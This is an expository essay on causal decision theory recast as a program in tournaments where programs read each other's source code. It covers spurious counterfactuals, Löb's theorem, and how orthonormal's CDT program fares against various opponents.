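# Causal decision theory as a program that substitutes actions into a game, and how it fares in program tournaments

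## Programs that play games against other programs

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice that says to pick the act with the best expected consequences, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed it between 1972 and 1981, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a box that may hold a million dollars, which philosophers still debate. In 2012 a writer on the forum LessWrong, under the name orthonormal, restated the theory as a computer program, the CDT program, and asked how it would do in games where each program receives the other's source code. Answering that question requires some game theory, the formula for causal decision theory, and an account of how much one program can find out about another.

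### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

Game theorists describe a simple game using a payoff matrix, a table with one cell for each combination of choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here come from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
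|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the action that earns a player the most points, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is Row's best reply in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that beats every alternative whatever the other player does.

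A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Howard adds a more cautious argument for defecting, which is that a defector gets at least 1, while a cooperator may get 0.

Most games are harder to solve. Rock, Paper, Scissors has no dominant action, and no pair of definite throws is stable, since at least one player would have done better with a different throw. In its equilibrium, both players use mixed strategies, which choose at random, and throw each sign a third of the time. Other games have several equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, an example in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998), the players get 2 and 1 if both choose *a*, 1 and 2 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently.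 Both matching pairs are equilibria. A player who chooses *a* while the other chooses *b* gets nothing, even though *a* belongs to an equilibrium. It would therefore help a great deal to know how the other player thinks, but the payoff matrix doesn't include that information.

### Causal decision theory and Newcomb's Problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several versions of the theory's formula. Lewis's is the most compact:

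EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(Kᵢ & A)

Here A is an act, and each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present act. P(Kᵢ) is the probability the agent gives to that hypothesis, and u is the utility of the outcome if the agent does A and the hypothesis holds. The agent should choose the act with the highest total.

The formula is causal because P(Kᵢ) is the same for every act. The rival view, evidential decision theory, uses the conditional probability of a state given the act, so it counts an act as better if the act is a sign of good things, even if the act does nothing to cause them.

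Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q, and defecting has 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is one point higher for every q. Now suppose the other player is a psychological twin who is certain to choose the same way. The expected payoff conditional on cooperating is 2, and conditional on defecting it is only 1, so the evidential theorist cooperates. The causal theorist replies that their choice can't affect the twin, who is in another room, so defecting still yields one point more.

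Newcomb's Problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure in a starker form. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this.

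| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory takes both boxes because the choice can't change whether the opaque box is full. If p is the agent's probability that it is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Using probabilities conditional on the choice favors one box instead. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, one box is then worth $900,000 on average and two boxes are worth $101,000.

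The usual complaint about causal decision theory is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality, and that anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

### The rules of the tournament

Arguments about Newcomb's predictor often turn into arguments about free will and backwards causation. To avoid those subjects, Howard replaced the people in the story with programs, on the ground that this often makes a philosophical problem much clearer. *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* (orthonormal, 2012) gives a similar reason for using a wholly artificial setting, which is that it removes complications of real decisions that have little to do with decision theory, such as an agent's uncertainty about whether its memory is accurate.

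In an imaginary tournament, a programmer submits a program, X, which plays against other programs one at a time. In each round, X plays a game G against a program Y. Both programs receive the full source code of X, Y and G, and each then outputs a move. Each has its own source of random numbers, so it can play mixed strategies. Neither program remembers earlier rounds or rewrites its own code, so programs can't build reputations or retaliate for earlier moves.

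The payoff depends only on the two outputs. If X can output x₁, …, xₙ and Y can output y₁, …, yₘ, then X's programmer receives U(xᵢ, yⱼ) when X outputs xᵢ and Y outputs yⱼ. This excludes games that pay a bonus to programs written in a particular style. Apart from determining X's output, X's code can affect the payoff only through Y, which may output different moves against different opponents.

The programmer does not know in advance which games will come up. Rivals who want prizes for themselves wrote some of the opponents. Other opponents are test cases, such as a program that cooperates with everybody, and some may be exact copies of X, but the copies' winnings go to somebody else. There are enough prizes for everyone, so the aim is to get the highest expected payoff per round, and beating the opponent has no value in itself.

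Newcomb's Problem fits these rules with a small adjustment. Let Y be the predictor, with the outputs "fill the box" and "leave it empty", and give Y a high payoff when its output matches X's choice and a low payoff when it does not. The predictor is then an ordinary player, and it can predict X's choice because it has X's source code. orthonormal's *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* (2012), an informal introduction that appeared eleven days before Part I, argues that the problem is fair because the result depends only on which action the predictor foresees, not on the reasoning behind it.

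The programmers behind each match are also playing a game, in which each programmer's move is the program they submit. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium.

### From Binmore's players to orthonormal's series

Programs had competed in the Prisoner's Dilemma before anyone proposed showing them each other's code. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of 1980, each pair of programs played around 200 rounds, and a program's only information about its opponent was the opponent's past moves. In *Modeling Rational Players*, the economist Ken Binmore (1987) suggested that if the players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), the game can begin with an exchange of their Gödel numbers. A Gödel number encodes an entire text as a single whole number, so players who exchange these numbers are exchanging their source code. Howard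 credits Binmore with a version in which the players wear their numbers on their foreheads.

Binmore wanted an account of rationality that could deal with foolish opponents as well as wise ones. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a passage in which he compares a theory that cannot do this to a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that he played correctly and the others did not. Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, and he did not expect the exchange of numbers to change that.

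Howard described a tournament in which the players are masked, so they cannot recognise opponents they have met before, but each can inspect its opponent's program. His program MIRROR cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, where everyone plays everyone else once, each defector gets 1 point from each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. R. P. McAfee had reached the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper.

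Economists and computer scientists went on to study which outcomes such programs can sustain. The 2012 series instead used the setting to write down decision theories, including causal decision theory, precisely enough that one could check what each one does in a given match.

### How a program can contain its own description

MIRROR has to compare the opponent's text with its own, and it is not obvious that it can. A program cannot simply store its full listing as quoted text, because the listing would have to contain both a complete copy of itself and the instructions around that copy, which would make it longer than itself. The organisers could supply each program with its own code, as the 2012 rules do, but this isn't necessary.

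A trick called quining makes this unnecessary. The program has two parts. The first is a set of instructions, and the second is a copy of those instructions inside quotation marks. The instructions are to write out the quoted text twice, first without the quotation marks and then with them. This produces the first part followed by the second, which together make up the whole program. No single line holds the complete listing, but the program can rebuild it whenever it needs it. Howard gives one version in English and another in 37 lines of BASIC.

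Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that the trick works for any program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that the same technique can give two programs access to each other's source code. This doesn't require an infinite nesting of listings inside listings.

MIRROR compares programs only letter by letter. Howard notes that adding a few spaces to one line of MIRROR produces a program that behaves the same way, but the two versions will defect against each other. To do better, a program has to work out what its opponent's code does.

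### The inference module

The natural first idea is for X to simulate Y by running it on X's code, then reply to the move it outputs. This works against a program that always throws Rock, where X should throw Paper instead of playing the equilibrium strategy. It fails when Y also simulates its opponent, because X runs Y, which runs X, and so on, and neither ever outputs a move. Howard limited the computing time, which stops the regress but does not produce a prediction.

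A program can also reason about code without running it. Suppose that Y's code performs a trillion steps of arithmetic, discards the result and outputs Rock. Simulating Y would take a trillion steps, but a short proof shows that the arithmetic doesn't affect the output. The part of a program that searches for such proofs is its inference module. X gives the module a statement, such as "Y outputs Rock in this round", and the module returns "true", "false" or "unknown". In orthonormal's account, a well-written module always stops and is never wrong, but it sometimes returns "unknown". A sloppy module can get stuck in an endless search, and a bad one sometimes gives a wrong answer.

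Better programming cannot remove the price. The halting problem asks for a program that decides, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, and it is a basic theorem of computer science that no such program exists. The argument carries over to moves in a game. Take any inference module that always stops and never errs, and write a program, call it Contrary, that does the following:

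1. It rebuilds its own text by quining and asks the module whether "Contrary outputs C" is true.
2. If the answer is "true", it outputs D.
3. If the answer is "false", it outputs C.
4. If the answer is "unknown", it outputs D.

The answer "true" would be wrong because Contrary would then output D, and "false" would be wrong because Contrary would then output C. A module that never errs must therefore answer "unknown", and Contrary then outputs D. Anyone who trusts the module can predict this move by following the same argument, but the module itself cannot predict it.

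As orthonormal observes, an ordinary match may cause the same trouble as a perverse program like Contrary if X tries to deduce Y's output while Y tries to deduce X's. Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. Suppose both players are programs without random numbers, and each predicts the other perfectly. If the first shows heads, the second will foresee it and show tails, but then the first will foresee that and show tails as well. No pair of moves is consistent with both predictions. Binmore had already drawn the general conclusion that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game itself.

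Every program in the tournament needs a move to fall back on when the module returns "unknown", and the choice of that move can matter a lot. Rubinstein studied machines that may run for ever, and assumed that a player whose machine does so makes some fixed default move. In the Battle of the Sexes, if both defaults are *b*, a machine that simulates its opponent and copies the result makes a best reply to every opponent. The two moves always match, because the machine copies its opponent's move if the simulation ends, and both players default to *b* if it never ends. More generally, in any two-player game whose default moves form a Nash equilibrium, there is a machine for each player that always makes a best reply. With other defaults there may be no such machine.

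orthonormal's fallback is likewise a Nash equilibrium of the game, and where there are several the programmer has to pick one. Different decision theories can share both this fallback and the inference module. They part company over which statements they ask the module to prove.

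## Why a program cannot safely choose by proving what would happen if it acted

The most direct way to use an inference module is to ask it what each action would pay. A program that does this is a naive program. *Decision Theories* sets it out in three steps:

1. For each possible output xᵢ, the program tries to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs xᵢ, then the payoff is uᵢ".
2. If it finds such a proof for every xᵢ, it outputs the xᵢ with the highest uᵢ.
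3. If it fails for any xᵢ, it plays a Nash equilibrium of the game.

The naive program can choose $1 over $10. It looks safe because the module never proves anything false and the worst case seems to be an equilibrium. According to the LessWrong writer cousin_it, Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice the problem.

### A true statement that gives bad advice

Suppose X plays a game with no opponent, in which it gets $1 for outputting *a* and $10 for outputting *b*. X ought to prove "if X outputs *a*, the payoff is $1" and "if X outputs *b*, the payoff is $10", and then output *b*. But the following is just as consistent:

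1. X proves "X outputs *a*".
2. X proves "if X outputs *a*, the payoff is $1".
3. X proves "if X outputs *b*, the payoff is $0".
4. X outputs *a*, because $1 is more than $0.

Line 3 is true, even though the game pays $10 for *b*. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. X outputs *a*, so "X outputs *b*" is false, which makes "if X outputs *b*, the payoff is $0" true. "If X outputs *b*, the payoff is a million dollars" is true for the same reason.

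Line 3 is a spurious counterfactual, a statement of the form "if I did this, that would follow" that is true only because the agent does not do it. People who say "if I took the ten-dollar bill, I would get nothing" are making a claim about the bill. The naive program treats the logical conditional as if it had that meaning, which it does not.

If the module is sound, the payoff it proves for the action X actually takes must be the real one, because the "if" part of that statement is true. The module can attach false payoffs only to the actions X rejects, and since X never takes those actions, running X never exposes the error.

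### Löb's theorem

The bad sequence is consistent, but it is not obvious that any program would follow it. Line 1 is especially puzzling, because X seems to prove what it will do before it has a reason to do it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains how this can happen.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which are strong enough to express claims about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then it also proves S. With □S for "S is provable", Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the theorem as

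□(□S → S) → □S

This is surprising because "if S is provable, then S is true" sounds like a harmless claim that the system is reliable. The theorem implies that the system can prove this claim only when it can also prove S.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quining program does. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove both L and that L is provable, so it can prove S. By assumption, if S is provable then S is true. So if L is provable, then S is true. This is the statement L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and S follows.

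### How the program finds the bad proof

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) analyses a program, X, that works like the naive program. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a rival to causal decision theory.) For each action, X goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which Peano arithmetic proves "if X outputs this action, the payoff is this". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. To keep the search from running for ever, X is given an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a statement is provable.

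In the game with $1 and $10, suppose that X asks about $0, then $1, then $10, and that it chooses *a* if there is a tie. Both look like innocent design decisions. Let S be the statement "X does not output *b*". Peano arithmetic can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then "if X outputs *b*, the payoff is $0" is provable too, because its "if" part is provably false.
3. X asks about $0 first, so it records $0 for *b*.
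4. The game's code shows that *a* pays $1, so X records $1 for *a*, or $0 if a proof of that also exists.
5. In both cases *a* does at least as well as *b*, and *a* wins ties, so X outputs *a*.
6. X therefore does not output *b*, which means that S is true.
7. Lines 1 to 6 prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

Since S is provable, X records $0 for *b*, outputs *a* and collects $1. Nothing in the derivation is false, and more computing time would not help.

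The same argument does not also prove that X outputs *b*, which would contradict the first result. If "X does not output *a*" were provable, X would record $0 for *a*, but it might also record $0 for *b*, and *a* would win the tie. The argument therefore works in only one direction, which depends on the order of the questions and the rule for ties. The argument also requires that Peano arithmetic can prove, from X's code, which proof X will find first. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this particular piece of self-knowledge is dangerous.

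Reversing the order fixes this example. If X checks $10 first, a proof that X does not output *a* would cause X to record $10 for *a*. X would then output *a*, contradicting the proof. Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, so there is no such proof, and X correctly records $1 for *a* and $10 for *b*. Benson-Tilsen shows that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the actual payoffs are.

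Vladimir Nesov had earlier suggested a rule with the same effect, known as "playing chicken with the universe." Before looking at payoffs, X checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately. A sound proof system will therefore never contain such a proof. The rule works for this idealised program, but Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying because the program deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether a program that could edit its own code would keep the rule. One reader of *Decision Theories* gave the example of a president who proves that they won't push the nuclear button and therefore has to push it. This could happen only if the proof system were inconsistent.

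### Why the quick repairs fail

orthonormal considers three simpler repairs. The first is to forbid X from using "X outputs *a*" as a step in any proof. The trouble is that X can prove the same thing in disguise. Gödel numbering turns claims about programs into claims about whole numbers, so a piece of ordinary-looking arithmetic may amount to a claim about X's output. X would have to recognise every possible encoding of its own inference module, and orthonormal notes that this is provably impossible.

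Trusting that the sensible proof will turn up first is not a safe repair either. That proof seems simpler, since it only has to work out what the game pays, while the spurious proof relies on Löb's theorem. But Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that a module can return only valid proofs and still mislead the program. Slepnev also wrote the model that Benson-Tilsen analysed.

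In his example, the game pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The program receives a proof from a module called Q and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the program takes that action. To show that action 1 is best, Q would need to prove this claim:

*If the program outputs 1, the payoff is 5, and if it does not output 1, the payoff is at most 5.*

Q searches all possible proofs for one that proves this claim, and ignores the rest. Suppose the claim is provable. Then Q will find the proof, and the program will accept it, output 1 and receive 5. This makes the first half of the claim true, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is therefore provable, and the program gets only 5.

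The program has to refer to Q by its code. As cousin_it explains, a proof given to the program directly would have to make statements about a program reading that same proof, and it could never be long enough to contain itself. A reference to Q avoids this problem because it is short no matter how long a proof Q produces.

Nesov remarked in the comments that Q differs from a normal module only in that it rejects the natural proofs, which is enough to make the statement it is trying to prove true. A programmer is unlikely to write Q by accident, but cousin_it points out that an ordinary module can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the game performs a long calculation before paying 10. A proof that the better action pays 10 must work through that calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it only needs to show that the program never reaches that part of the code. If the module tries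 actions with short proofs first, it may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended with a payoff of 0 instead, the same spurious proof could lead the program to the right action for a bad reason.

In some games the sensible statement has no proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a game in which action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The program takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would yield 10. Mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 looks like the better choice. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the program never finds the proof and takes action 2. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic,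 which therefore proves that the program would take action 1 only if arithmetic were inconsistent, and hence that "if the program takes action 1, the payoff is 0". Because only this spurious statement has a proof, looking for the shortest proof does not help.

orthonormal also asked whether the game's code could mislead a program whose module is well behaved and checks proofs in order of length. A commenter called gRR made several attempts to build such a game. In the most developed one, the game searches for a proof that the program outputs 1, up to some very large length. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else. If it doesn't, it pays 10 for action 2 and 0 for everything else. A program that outputs 2 always gets 10, since no valid proof can show that it outputs 1.

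gRR argued that the naive program would nevertheless output 1. If the game finds its proof, action 1 really is the best choice, the program can prove this, and it will output 1. So if "the program outputs 1" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem does the rest. *Decision Theories* cites this as a proof, but it has a gap. gRR has to rule out the possibility that the program first finds an argument for some other action, and claims that there can be no true argument for another action if action 1 is strictly best. cousin_it replied with a counterexample. If the program outputs 2 and receives 0, then "if it outputs 1, the payoff is 1, and otherwise the payoff is less than 1" is true, and so is the corresponding statement in favour of action 2. Each contains a conditional with a false "if" part, so gRR's proof fails because of the same feature of logic that it was meant to exploit. The game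 may still work as intended, but gRR's argument does not establish that. cousin_it's own construction is not affected.

The third repair is to prove only how the opponent would reply. X proves statements of the form "if X outputs xᵢ, then Y outputs yⱼ" and looks up the payoff in the matrix. orthonormal could not see how an opponent would exploit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and there is a short argument that none can. Suppose X cooperates while Y defects. Since X did cooperate, what it proved about cooperating must be true, so the payoff it looked up was 0. Every entry in the matrix for defecting is 1 or 3, so X would have defected, even if what it had proved about defecting was spurious. The fallback would not lead X to cooperate either, since the only equilibrium is to defect. A naive program without the matrix lacks this protection, because it might "prove" that defecting gives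 −1000.

This repair still leaves two problems. X needs a trusted source to supply the matrix, because it can't safely work out the payoffs from the game's code. Spurious statements about the opponent can also still greatly reduce X's payoff. Suppose X plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. X could prove that the copy will do whatever X does, which makes cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1. But if X defects, "if X cooperates, the copy defects" is also true. A program that finds that statement first calculates a payoff of 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects, and so does the copy. The same problem arises in Newcomb's problem. If X takes both boxes, it is true that "if X takes one box, the predictor leaves that box empty", and a program that relies on this statement will take both boxes.

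Replacing proofs with probabilities does not avoid the difficulty either. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that action a probability of 0. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its expected payoff given that action is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Dmytry, a commenter on cousin_it's post, suggested giving the program a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action has a probability of exactly 0. cousin_it answered that in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has its own copy of the program, this raises the question of whether both copies use the same random draw. If they do, the programmer has in effect told the program where its copies are. If they use separate draws, a random change in one copy gives no information about the other, so the original problem remains.

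### Is this only a problem for unlimited computers?

One reader of *Decision Theories* objected that all this comes from assuming unlimited computing power, while programs in a real contest have to finish within a fixed number of steps. The reader argued that X could prove what it outputs only by running itself, which would start an endless regress, so X would run out of time long before reaching any strange conclusion. The reader added that applied mathematicians don't use a theorem prover to analyse the program that is using it. They replace their own output with a symbol, try different values for it, and see which gives the highest payoff.

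orthonormal replied that the inference module was never supposed to be infinite, and that the first example of the problem used a program that checked only proofs below a certain length. X doesn't have to run itself either, because it can prove facts about code without running it.

In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it spends a limited time looking for a proof that one choice leads to more money than the other. If it finds a proof that favours the $5, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the time limit is long enough, the agent finds a proof, through Löb's theorem, that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since the code takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof. The usual form of Löb's theorem also puts no limit on proof length,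 so a full argument about a limited search needs a version that tracks length.

The objection is stronger against some of the other examples. No computer could supply Benson-Tilsen's oracle. cousin_it's module Q could run on a real computer, but he notes that it would take exponential time, and he did not find a faster version. So the problem does not depend on infinite computing power, but these examples don't show that a realistically sized theorem prover would often run into it.

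orthonormal accepts the reader's point about how applied mathematicians work, but says that a program that replaces its own output with a symbol is no longer a naive program. It belongs to the same family as the CDT program. The naive program goes wrong because it relies on statements whose truth depends on its own output. "Y always throws Rock" is not a statement of this kind, since it is true whatever X does, and X can safely act on a proof of it. A safe program may therefore use only deductions that do not depend on what it will itself output. It then needs some other way to find out what its own actions would pay, which the CDT program does by substitution.

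## The algorithm, step by step

In April 2012, two weeks after setting out the naive program in *Decision Theories*, orthonormal published the CDT program. Both programs use an inference module, but the CDT program never uses it to infer what would follow from its own moves. It calculates the payoffs without assuming anything about what it will do, tries to prove what the opponent does, and plays the best reply.

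The listing below reconstructs the program, X, from orthonormal's prose description. X receives the code of the game G, its role (player 1 or player 2) and the code of its opponent Y. It can reproduce its own code by quining.

```
X(code of G, role, code of Y):

1.  For every pair of actions (x, y):
        copy the code of G, writing x in place of the call to X
        and y in place of the call to Y
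        U(x, y) = what the edited copy pays X
        V(x, y) = what the edited copy pays Y

2.  default = X's part in a Nash equilibrium of the matrix (U, V)

3.  For every action y:
        ask the inference module whether
        "Y(code of G, other role, code of X) outputs y" is true

4.  If the module answered "true" for some y:
        output the x with the highest U(x, y)
        (if several tie, the first of them)
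    Otherwise:
        output default
```

### Reading the payoff matrix from the game's code

The Prisoner's Dilemma, written as a program, might look like this:

```
G:
    x = X(code of G, 1, code of Y)
    y = Y(code of G, 2, code of X)
    if x = C and y = C:  pay X 2 and Y 2
    if x = C and y = D:  pay X 0 and Y 3
    if x = D and y = C:  pay X 3 and Y 0
    if x = D and y = D:  pay X 1 and Y 1
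```

The first two lines run the players, and G could just as well run them in the other order or at the same time. The remaining lines turn their outputs into payoffs.

To find U(D, C), X makes a copy of this code in which the first line reads "x = D" and the second reads "y = C". Running the copy gives payoffs of 3 and 0, which X enters in the matrix. Filling the whole matrix takes four such substitutions, or nine for Rock, Paper, Scissors.

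Neither player runs during this calculation, and the edited code doesn't mention either of them. "U(D, C) = 3" is therefore just arithmetic, like "2 + 3 = 5", and it holds whether X defects or cooperates. The conditional "if X outputs D and Y outputs C, then X gets 3" is less useful because, if X cooperates, it is true with any number in place of the 3.

This solves the game that the naive program failed, in which X gets $1 for *a* and $10 for *b*. X calculates that substituting *a* produces code that pays $1 and substituting *b* produces code that pays $10, so it outputs *b*. The spurious proof began by supposing that X provably does not output *b*. That supposition doesn't help prove anything about the edited code, because X is no longer in it.

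Because it uses substitution, X also doesn't need the trusted source that the repaired naive program needed to supply the matrix when it predicted only the opponent's reply.

One of the two conditions is that G must use the players only by running them and looking at their outputs. gRR's game breaks this condition because it searches for a proof about what X outputs. Replacing the call to X would leave that search in place, still referring to X's code. The tournament rules exclude games like this by making the payoff depend only on the two outputs.

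The module must also be able to compute the payoffs from the edited code. If G performs an enormous calculation before assigning payoffs, X may be unable to fill in a cell of the matrix. Without a complete matrix, X may also be unable to find an equilibrium, which would leave it with no fallback. orthonormal assumes that the module is good enough for the games in the tournament.

### Choosing the default

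X next looks for a Nash equilibrium of the matrix and keeps its own strategy from that equilibrium as the default. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the default is to defect. The Battle of the Sexes has two matching equilibria, so the programmer has to decide in advance whether X should favour *a* or *b*.

This step is the only one that uses V, the opponent's payoffs. X needs them because an equilibrium depends on both players' payoffs, but it doesn't try to raise or lower them. A reader asked orthonormal about a game in which one cell pays 2 to the row player and −1 to the column player, and the other three pay both players nothing. That cell has the highest combined payoff, and the reader asked whether a program would accept the loss to benefit a copy of itself. orthonormal answered that the CDT program, playing the columns, would choose the other column. The program maximizes only its own payoff,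 so it chooses 0 over −1 even though its copy then misses out on 2 points.

Some games have only a mixed equilibrium. To keep the code simple, orthonormal suggests treating the mixture as an extra action and adding a row and a column for it. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the row player's payoffs become:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
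| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mixture** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Mixture" means throwing each sign a third of the time. Every action earns 0 on average against it, so neither player gains by leaving the bottom-right cell, which makes that cell an equilibrium of the larger table. X can store "Mixture" as its default, just as it stores "defect".

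X uses an equilibrium instead of a guess because the opponent can read X's code, including any guess in it. If X estimated from experience that most programs favour Rock, for example, and threw Paper, the opponent could throw Scissors. The primer *Decision Theories*, by orthonormal, points out that an agent can sometimes treat another agent as a fixed fact or an ordinary random variable "and get away with it", but that doing so may leave it open to exploitation. The CDT program treats its opponent as a fixed fact only when it has a proof.

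### Deducing the opponent's move

In the third step, X tries to prove a statement about the move Y makes in this match. The statement contains the real inputs, including X's own code. A proof that Y usually throws Rock, or throws Rock against simpler programs, would not be enough, because Y may have a special rule for X.

This brings back some of the circularity that made the naive program fail. Y may choose its move by analysing X, so X may have to deduce something about itself to deduce Y's move. But the conclusion, "Y outputs Rock", has no "if" part, so it can't be spuriously true. The module never proves anything false, so if it proves that Y outputs Rock, Y does output Rock.

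The order of the questions is also less dangerous than it was for the naive program. Y makes only one move in a match, so a sound module can't return "true" for both Rock and Paper.

X then compares how its own actions do against the move it has deduced. If that move is Rock, X reads down the Rock column of the matrix. Every entry in the column comes from substitution, so the entries are correct even for actions that X never takes.

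X holds Y's move fixed when comparing its own actions. Substituting a different action into the first line of G's code doesn't change the second line, and Y still receives X's original code. X therefore never checks whether Y would have moved differently against a program that chose differently.

### Three matches

**Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that always plays Rock.** X reads the matrix and stores the mixture as its default. The code of Y consists of an instruction to output Rock, and the module quickly proves that it does. The Rock column gives X these payoffs:

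- U(Rock, Rock) = 0
- U(Paper, Rock) = 1
- U(Scissors, Rock) = −1

X throws Paper and wins 1 point each round, for a total of 300 points over 300 rounds. The default would have won about 0. A program that always played its equilibrium strategy would be safe in this game, but it would win nothing on average, even against an opponent this easy to beat.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a constant cooperator Y, X defects by default. The module proves that Y cooperates, so X compares U(C, C) = 2 with U(D, C) = 3 and defects. X gets 3 and Y gets 0. X would have defected even without the proof.

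Some readers find this odd behaviour for a good program. In comments on *Decision Theories Part 3.5: Halt, Melt and Catch Fire*, a later instalment of the series, orthonormal defends it, arguing that an opponent that always makes the same move is effectively part of the environment, and that playing correctly against it is the same as winning a one-player game, which a rational program should at least be able to do.

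One commenter there disagreed and proposed a program that cooperates with exactly those opponents that cooperate with a constant cooperator. This program takes little computation and is easy for others to predict. It defects against X because X defects against a constant cooperator. Suppose X meets one constant cooperator and *n* of the commenter's programs. X gets 3 from the cooperator and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 3 + *n*. A program that cooperated with all of them would get 2 + 2*n*, which equals X's total when *n* is 1 and exceeds it when *n* is 2 or more.

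orthonormal replied that no program can earn the goodwill of every opponent of this kind without becoming exploitable. Another programmer might submit a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with a constant defector, and anyone who tried to please it would get 0 from the defector. orthonormal also regards such opponents as not really trying to maximise their own payoffs. That is a reason for caring less about them, but it doesn't alter the arithmetic for a tournament that contains several.

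In Rock, Paper, Scissors, X can face an opponent Y that it cannot analyse. Y can be similar to Contrary, the program that queries a module about its own output and then makes the answer false. Y copies the inference module from X's code and uses it to check whether "Y outputs Rock" is true. Y outputs Paper if the module returns "true", and Rock if it returns "false" or "unknown".

As with Contrary, the module has to answer "unknown", and Y throws Rock. X asks the module the same question and also gets "unknown". The module can't answer "true" for Paper or Scissors either, since Y throws neither. With no deduced move, X plays its default mixture, which earns 0 on average.

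Y throws Rock in this match, just as the constant program did, but X gets 0 instead of 1. A person who trusts the module can work out that Paper would win. X cannot use that argument, because the argument depends on the module never being wrong, which the module can't prove about itself.

This can happen even when the opponent isn't perverse. *Decision Theories Part 3.5: Halt, Melt and Catch Fire* discusses two short programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. AntiFairBot makes the same search, but defects if it finds a proof and cooperates otherwise. Suppose the two play each other with equally powerful modules. If FairBot found a proof early on that AntiFairBot cooperates, FairBot would cooperate. AntiFairBot would have time to prove this and would defect, which contradicts FairBot's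 proof. If AntiFairBot found a proof that FairBot cooperates, AntiFairBot would defect. FairBot could then have no proof that AntiFairBot cooperates, so it would defect, which contradicts AntiFairBot's proof.

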